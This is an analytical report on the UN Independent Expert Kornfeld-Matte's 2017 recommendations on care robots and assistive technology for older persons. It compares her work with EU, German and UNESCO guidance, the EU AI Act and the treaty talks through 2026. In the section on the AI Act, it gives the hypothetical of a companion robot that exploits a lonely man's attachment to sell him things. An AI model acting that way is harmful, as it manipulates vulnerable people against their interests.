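Kornfeld-Matte wants states to include essential assistive devices in health insurance or social protection schemes and give financial help to people who need it. She also asks them to consider waiving import duties on devices that domestic companies do not make. She says age alone must not decide who qualifies. Some disability benefits and mobility allowances that people can use to buy devices have age limits, which she calls age discrimination. Under such a limit, a woman who loses the use of her legs at 60 might get help with a wheelchair, while another with the same injury at 70 gets none.

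A device that people can get only in cities, or only in homes for older persons, does not meet Kornfeld-Matte's standard for access. Japan's robot subsidies in 2017 would have failed on both counts, because about 28 per cent of the homes that Eggleston and colleagues studied were in prefectures with no subsidy, and the scheme paid nursing homes rather than older people living in their own homes. By 2019, 43 of the 47 prefectures had introduced a subsidy, which closed most of the geographic gap.

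Kornfeld-Matte says that promoting robots must not detract from efforts to give everyone basic devices, and that health budgets should not favour expensive machines for a privileged few. AGE Platform Europe agreed in its response, noting that many older people still lack hearing aids or wheelchairs. It also welcomed her criticism of age barriers and called for a range of affordable support.

These requests are reasonable, but states must also keep traditional care available, so they would have to pay for robots, wheelchairs and home helps, and would lose much of the saving that made robots attractive. Kornfeld-Matte accepts that affordability is subject to "progressive realization", which lets states work towards it as their resources allow. A government could therefore begin with hearing aids and leave robots for later, which would fit her priorities well.

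Manufacturers aim mainly at high-income markets, so for poorer countries she recommends shared research, economic and technical assistance, and guidance on buying devices and training people to use them. In the Council, Botswana called for international cooperation to narrow the gap, and the human rights organisation Rencontre africaine pour la défense des droits de l'homme asked what the solutions were. According to UN Geneva's summary, Kornfeld-Matte answered that the problem needed international action, but the summary does not record any suggestion about who should pay.

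### Australia's objection

Australia challenged the legal basis for these recommendations. According to UN Geneva, Australia agreed that assistive technology could help persons with disabilities, including some older persons, enjoy an adequate standard of living. But it said that international human rights law contained no "right to assistive technology" or "right to assisted living in old age". In its view, proposing new rights drew attention away from states' failure to implement existing ones.

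Kornfeld-Matte's legal survey confirms that Australia was right about the treaties. She instead derives a state's duty to provide support, including devices, from the rights to an adequate standard of living and to health. Some people cannot enjoy these rights without support, so a state must provide that support to fulfil them. She takes much of this reasoning from the UN Special Rapporteur on the rights of persons with disabilities, who holds a similar post. She also asks others to "explore further" what a right to assisted living would contain, without claiming that this right already exists.

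The derivation is sound, but the right it establishes is narrower than a right to technology. If a woman cannot wash without help, the state must provide a way for her to wash, but it can send a care worker instead of a machine. It must provide a device only if no other support would meet her need. This is consistent with Kornfeld-Matte's aim of keeping human care available. Her argument is weaker for older people without disabilities, because most of the law she relies on concerns people with disabilities.

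On the second day, Mexico treated the absence of new technologies from the treaties as a gap in protection. The summaries record no direct reply from Kornfeld-Matte to Australia. According to UN Geneva, she ended the debate by calling again for a binding instrument.

### Older people as designers

Kornfeld-Matte wants older people to be equal partners in designing products, planning and evaluating services, and making policy. She asks for special efforts to include migrants, indigenous people, minorities and people with complex needs, whom organisations of older persons may not adequately represent. The UK government agreed that technologies can reflect older people's needs and respect their rights only if older people are fully engaged in developing them.

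In the Dutch study *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, Harmsen, Adam and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people what they would want from a robot that recognises emotions and acts on its own. Only healthcare professionals asked for remote control and for limits on the content that users could see, while only people receiving care asked for help with household tasks. A company that had consulted only staff would have missed the request for household help.

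The same study shows how hard it is to include people with dementia. Of the 57 participants, 32 were professionals, 14 were family caregivers, seven were younger people with intellectual disabilities and four had dementia. All four lived independently when they joined. They had to be able to consent, and a relative or professional had to consider them capable of an interview. These conditions are sensible for research, but they mean that designers have to learn about severe dementia from other people.

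Kornfeld-Matte also recommends training older people and their carers to use a device and to judge its risks and benefits. The UK linked training to informed decisions, including decisions to refuse. Slovenia asked her in the Council how to promote rapid advances when users might struggle with frequent changes in the technology. The question matters because training at installation is of little use once an update has changed the controls. Her report does not discuss repeat training.

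Kornfeld-Matte's advice to researchers is vaguer. She wants them to follow the precautionary principle, which she explains as anticipating the potential impact of their work while encouraging progress. Stricter versions of the principle require developers to show that a product is acceptably safe before anyone uses it, whereas hers would allow almost any project as long as someone had considered the consequences.

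### Impact assessments, audits and a watchdog

Kornfeld-Matte recommends human rights impact assessments for assistive technology and robots, but does not say who must carry them out or what should happen if the results are bad. She wants developers, manufacturers, service providers, buyers and civil society to help draw up guidelines. She does not list older people, although she wants them to take part in almost everything else.

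She also calls for audits of algorithms and machine decisions, because biased data can lead a machine to discriminate. For example, a fall detector trained on recordings of people who walk unaided might miss falls from wheelchairs. An auditor could discover this by testing the detector with both groups. The UK government shared the concern about data that encode biases or ignore some groups' needs. It cited its own 2016 ethical framework as an example, but that framework covered the use of data within government and would not have applied to a robot manufacturer.

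Auditors need access to the software, which companies may prefer to keep secret. Kornfeld-Matte says companies must not use privacy as a pretext for withholding information needed to establish responsibility for harm or to challenge an automated decision. Even an audit with full access would probably not have predicted the extra falls associated with mobility robots in Japan. To detect harms like these, states would have to compare what happens to people before and after a robot is introduced. Her recommendation that states monitor whether support is adequate could include this comparison, but she does not suggest what they should measure.

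Kornfeld-Matte's recommendations on abuse conflict with her rules on consent and workers' privacy. She says that monitoring technology can deter and detect abuse, and that machines need to recognise abuse and intervene. But a camera that records an aide slapping a resident also monitors the aide, which her privacy rule forbids. Under her consent rules, an abusive aide could also refuse to be recorded.

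A care home could keep recordings sealed unless there is a complaint or an unexplained injury, and never use them to check how fast staff work. This would protect most of what workers reasonably want to keep private, but it would still require an exception to Kornfeld-Matte's consent rule.

Her most tentative recommendation concerns a watchdog on artificial intelligence. In paragraph 100 she recommends only "engaging in discussions" about establishing one, although AGE Platform Europe reported that she suggested establishing it. She asks that any watchdog address the situation of older persons and be based on human rights standards. She does not say whether it would be national or international, or whether it could inspect a manufacturer's software or take a dangerous robot out of use.

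## Other guidance from 2016 to 2020, and law and treaty talks up to 2026

On 16 February 2017, five months before Kornfeld-Matte recommended discussions about a watchdog, the European Parliament had already asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to consider an agency for robotics and artificial intelligence. The request was in a resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). Two of its paragraphs concern care robots, and it also covers driverless cars, drones and surgical robots.

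The engineering association IEEE published a first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, its advice to builders of autonomous systems, in December 2016 and a full edition in 2019. COMEST, a commission that advises UNESCO on the ethics of science, adopted a report on robotics on 14 September 2017, two days after the Human Rights Council finished debating Kornfeld-Matte's report. In 2018, Austria's Bioethics Commission issued an opinion on robots in the care of older people. An expert group that advised the European Commission wrote *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019. The German Ethics Council published *Robotics for Good Care*, which deals with older people and with younger people who have severe disabilities, in March 2020.

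### Legal rights or ethical principles

Kornfeld-Matte starts from states' obligations to people under treaties, while COMEST started from ethics. According to Genethique's *UNESCO’s ethics commission publishes a report on robotics*, COMEST wanted to "propose an ethical framework" and to encourage public scrutiny and dialogue. It also covered much more than care. British Pugwash's *Report of COMEST on Robotics Ethics* notes that it recommended a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

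IEEE and the EU expert group mixed the two approaches. IEEE's first general principle is respect for internationally recognised human rights. The expert group derived four ethical principles (respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) from fundamental rights, but did not cover what the law already requires. Neither text is legally binding on developers.

The European Parliament combined principles from medical ethics, such as doing good and avoiding harm, with the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It had a stronger legal basis for protecting data than Kornfeld-Matte, who relied on article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Parliament could cite the Charter's right to data protection and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which explicitly requires data minimisation. A woman in Munich whose fall detector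 stores a year of her movements can rely on that binding rule, while in a country with no such law she would have only Kornfeld-Matte's reading of article 17.

The German Ethics Council considers a robot justified only if it promotes, or at least does not compromise, the well-being of the person receiving care. It counts that person's own wishes and standards as part of their well-being, and leaves the final decision to them. If a nurse wanted a reluctant woman to use a robotic walking frame for her own good, the woman could refuse it under the Council's approach as well as under Kornfeld-Matte's. The two approaches differ when she can no longer decide.

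### Who must consent

The European Parliament's consent rule, as written, is even broader than Kornfeld-Matte's. The code of conduct annexed to the resolution asks robotics engineers to obtain informed consent before "any man-machine interaction", which, read literally, includes a robot greeting a visitor at the door. But the code is voluntary, and the Parliament wrote it for researchers and designers rather than for care homes that buy finished robots.

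Its model licences for designers and users are more practical. Designers should build in obvious opt-out switches, and users should consider people's privacy, for example by turning off video monitors during intimate procedures. Someone alone with a robot that had no opt-out switch could hardly use Kornfeld-Matte's right to opt out at any time.

The German Ethics Council says that people should learn what technology a care home uses before they register there. It says staff should explain the alternatives and the consequences of refusing, agree with the resident on the use of robots "if possible", and keep checking that the resident feels at ease with them.

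The German Ethics Council disagrees with Kornfeld-Matte about people who cannot consent. She allows nobody else to consent for them, whereas the Council would use the opinions of relatives, nurses and doctors to judge what would be good for the person according to their presumed wishes. A care home could then offer a robot to a man with advanced dementia. This method is close to the "best interpretation" of will and preferences that the Disability Convention's committee accepts as a last resort. Its weakness is that the Council does not ask for anyone independent, and a nurse whose work the robot lightens has a reason to believe that the man would have wanted it.

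Kornfeld-Matte, the European Parliament and the German Ethics Council all recognise that people may become attached to robots. The Ethics Council warns that having to exchange a robot could, at worst, lead to a depressive episode. Only Kornfeld-Matte forbids taking one away without consent, but her ban does not cover robots whose makers stop supporting them. As a partial solution, the Parliament recommends giving independent bodies the source code and design instructions for vital medical appliances, so that these bodies can repair and update the appliances if the supplier no longer does. The Parliament meant this for people with devices such as robotic prostheses, but it would also suit someone who depends on a robot to get out of bed.

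Kornfeld-Matte is also the only one of the three to consider whom a robot should obey when a nurse and an older person give it conflicting orders. On a related problem, Austria's Bioethics Commission wanted robots that are easy to reconfigure as practical needs change, according to the German Ethics Council's summary of its opinion. That would make it easier for an older person to change a routine the robot has learned.

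### Whether robots may replace human contact

In paragraphs 3 and 32 of its resolution, the European Parliament says that robots should complement people rather than replace them, that human contact is fundamental to care, and that removing it could dehumanise care. It also expects robots to take over automated tasks and leave carers more time for other work. Kornfeld-Matte makes all these points. Her explanation of the precautionary principle also resembles the one in the engineers' code. She may have drawn on the resolution, or both may have used an earlier source.

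The German Ethics Council agrees that robots should only complement human care. It also wants care guidelines to list the tasks that machines may take over, wholly or partly, and those that should stay free of robots because a machine might interfere with human encounters. Such a list would give care homes clearer instructions than Kornfeld-Matte's case-by-case approach.

The German Ethics Council notes that some people find a carer's presence in the bathroom so embarrassing that a machine would be a relief. A guideline that kept robots out of the bathroom would fail them. Kornfeld-Matte's rule that the older person chooses would serve them better, if the care home can afford both a robot and a carer.

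German opinion is fairly favourable to robots, even for intimate tasks. In a representative survey that the German Ethics Council cites, three quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to eat, drink or take medicine. Sixty-five per cent approved of one that helps people get up after a fall, and about half approved of one that helps them go to the toilet. But the question was about a hypothetical robot that worked perfectly. Only a few of the new care technologies that the German government had funded had reached the market.

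The German Ethics Council wants sufficient evidence that robots improve the quality of care before they become standard in regular care. Kornfeld-Matte does not require this, so residents might have to find out by experience whether a robot helps.

### Who pays for access

The European Parliament calls for equal access to assistive technology and, like Kornfeld-Matte, cites article 4 of the Disability Convention. The engineers' code treats affordable home-care robots as a matter of justice, but the resolution does not say who should pay for them.

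Germany's compulsory long-term care insurance is an obvious source of funding for care robots. About 3.4 million people in the country needed care in 2017, roughly three quarters of them at home. Insurers, care providers and welfare agencies jointly set expert standards that bind every long-term care insurance fund and registered care facility. The German Ethics Council reasons that if scientific evidence shows that some form of robot assistance is part of basic good care, insurance should cover it and care homes may have to offer it. Residents would then get this assistance even if it did not save the home money.

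The German Ethics Council also says that paying for robots must not take money from other parts of care or from efforts to improve conditions for carers. It mentions better pay and more staff, which Kornfeld-Matte did not mention in her reply to the Human Rights Council.

A country without care insurance cannot copy this system, and Kornfeld-Matte was writing for all UN member states. Unlike the European Parliament and the German Ethics Council, she addresses import duties and technical and economic help for poorer countries. She is also the only one of the three to condemn age limits on benefits that pay for devices.

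### Who is liable, and who enforces the rules

Suppose a lifting robot drops a woman and breaks her hip. Under the EU's 1985 directive on defective products, she would have to prove the injury, a defect in the robot, and that the defect caused the injury. The European Parliament doubted that this would work for robots that learn from experience, since they may behave in ways that nobody foresaw. It asked the European Commission to choose between two approaches after a thorough evaluation:

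- **Strict liability:** the woman proves only that she was hurt and that the robot's harmful behaviour caused it.
- **Risk management:** liability falls on whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, which might be the care home if it had skipped maintenance.

The Parliament also wanted compulsory insurance, possibly paid by producers, and a fund for victims of uninsured robots. Investigators would have access to the source code, and advanced robots would carry a "black box" that records what they did and why. Much of this would help the woman whichever approach the Commission chose, because her main difficulty would be finding out what went wrong.

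A more radical option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. But a robot has no money, so an injured person would gain nothing from suing it unless somebody had paid into a fund or bought insurance. The German Ethics Council holds that only persons can bear responsibility. It suggests liability without fault that no contract can exclude, and rules on the burden of proof, insurance and an emergency shutdown.

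Kornfeld-Matte makes no comparable recommendation. She wants companies to release the information needed to establish responsibility for harm, but does not say who should compensate the woman or what she would have to prove. This is a serious omission because consent does not protect people from a machine that malfunctions. It also leaves open a question she had herself raised after visiting Singapore.

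The EU has since enacted part of what the European Parliament wanted. The Commission proposed a directive on liability for artificial intelligence in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the 1985 rules still apply to robots already in use.

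The European Parliament cannot create an agency or a liability rule by resolution. It can only ask the Commission to propose one. The Austrian and German bodies also have only advisory powers. The EU expert group recommended that any system that might harm fundamental rights be assessed for those effects before it is developed, much as Kornfeld-Matte had recommended human rights impact assessments. The group could not require companies to carry out these assessments.

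### What the EU AI Act requires of care robots

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, does bind companies. It imposes different duties according to risk, and these start on different dates.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that distorts people's behaviour by exploiting vulnerability due to age or disability, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a companion robot that uses a lonely man's attachment to it to sell him things he cannot afford. Since August 2026, AI systems that deal directly with people have had to disclose that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who uses a system to recognise emotions must also tell the people exposed to it.

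The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A care robot is high-risk if, for example, it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Its manufacturer must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep records, allow human oversight and protect the robot against cyberattack. Under the 2024 text, these duties begin for such products in August 2027. A robot that only chats or reminds people to drink may not be subject to these duties.

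The duty to examine training data partly meets Kornfeld-Matte's demand for audits of algorithms. The Act does less to meet her demand for impact assessments. It requires public bodies and providers of public services to assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but only for a separate list of uses, such as recognising emotions or deciding who receives public benefits. A lifting robot that is high-risk only because it is a medical device needs no such assessment. The Act also does not give older people a right to refuse a robot or to have a human carer instead.

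### The report's use at the UN

The clearest record of the report's use is a 2018 article in the magazine *UN Chronicle*. In it, Kornfeld-Matte wrote that the report would be "one of the inputs" for discussions in 2019 on autonomy, independence, and long-term and palliative care. These were to take place in the Open-ended Working Group on Ageing, which the General Assembly had created to look for gaps in older persons' rights. Her remark shows that delegates were due to have the report before them, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

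The article mostly summarises the report, including its questionable claim that article 17 sets out data minimisation. Kornfeld-Matte was still tentative about enforcement, writing that there was a need to "further explore" ways to monitor robots and hold someone accountable for them.

A 2018 conference in Vienna included a panel on what robotics and automation mean for human rights. The talks listed on ageing.at include one by Markus Vincze on robots as helpers and one by Michelle Johnson on why rehabilitation robots should be adaptable, affordable and supportive of autonomy. Kornfeld-Matte had raised similar issues, but none of the titles mentions her report, so the panel is not evidence of its influence.

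### The treaty on older persons' rights

Kornfeld-Matte had called for a binding instrument in 2017. In April 2025, the Human Rights Council set up an intergovernmental working group to draft a treaty, according to *A major step forward for the rights of older persons* (2026) by the Canadian association Federal Retirees. The draft of that decision, the UN's *Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group for the Elaboration of a Legally Binding Instrument* (2025), lists 29 sponsoring states. Argentina, Brazil, Gambia, the Philippines and Slovenia lead the process as its core group.

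The working group first met in Geneva on 18 and 19 February 2026. According to HelpAge's *A turning point in Geneva for older people’s rights*, governments mainly discussed how the group would work. GANHRI, an alliance of national human rights institutions, reports in *NHRIs contribute to first meeting of Intergovernmental Working Group* (2026) that they did not agree on a procedural framework.

The first substantive session ran from 13 to 17 July. The International Federation on Ageing (2026) described it as a transition to collective drafting, but the debate on 14 July was still about the treaty's structure and guiding principles. Technology came up several times that day, as an automatic transcript, the UN's *Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons (IGWG)* (2026), records:

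| State | What it asked for |
|---|---|
| Israel | Discussion of artificial intelligence and the digital gap, which may affect access to services and information |
| Kuwait | Access to digital services, and the use of assistive technology |
| Andorra | Explicit protection for free and informed consent, legal capacity, independent living and digital inclusion |

None of these three statements mentioned robots or offered wording for an article. Israel and Kuwait were concerned about older people who are cut off from technology. Kornfeld-Matte shared that concern, but she also wanted to protect people from machines they had not chosen. Andorra's request comes closest to that second aim, since a general right to informed consent could cover robots without mentioning them.

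New Zealand made a request that could matter as much for care robots, although it did not mention technology. According to the UN transcript, it said that the new treaty should not weaken existing standards, particularly on the rights of women and girls and of persons with disabilities. If the new treaty let a daughter consent to a robot on behalf of her father with dementia, it would fall below the standard of the Disability Convention, as the Convention's committee interprets it. The drafters will have to follow the committee, as Kornfeld-Matte did, or allow the kind of exception that the German Ethics Council makes.

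In a draft resolution for the UN General Assembly's eightieth session, the Group of 77 and China noted the importance of equal access to assistive technology for older people. The draft was not a proposal for the treaty.

The core group presented its timetable at a meeting on 17 July, transcribed in the UN's *8th Meeting, 1st session of the Intergovernmental Working Group on Older Persons*. The second session, scheduled for 26 to 30 October 2026, was to open with an announcement about five facilitators, each responsible for one part of the treaty. A call for written contributions was to follow in November. The facilitators would then consult governments and others until April 2027, prepare draft elements by June, and submit a first full draft in October 2027.

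Mexico warned that the October session might merely repeat July's statements and suggested collecting written contributions beforehand. Czechia asked how the drafters would close gaps in protection without duplicating existing treaties, a milder form of Australia's 2017 objection. The Commissioner for Older People for Northern Ireland's *Supporting the next steps towards strengthening the human rights of older people* records that the commissioners for Northern Ireland and Wales issued a joint statement on 26 October, ahead of the talks.

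Under this timetable, even draft elements are not due before mid-2027. As of December 2026, there is therefore no draft article on assistive technology, robots or artificial intelligence, and states can still propose one during the facilitators' consultations.
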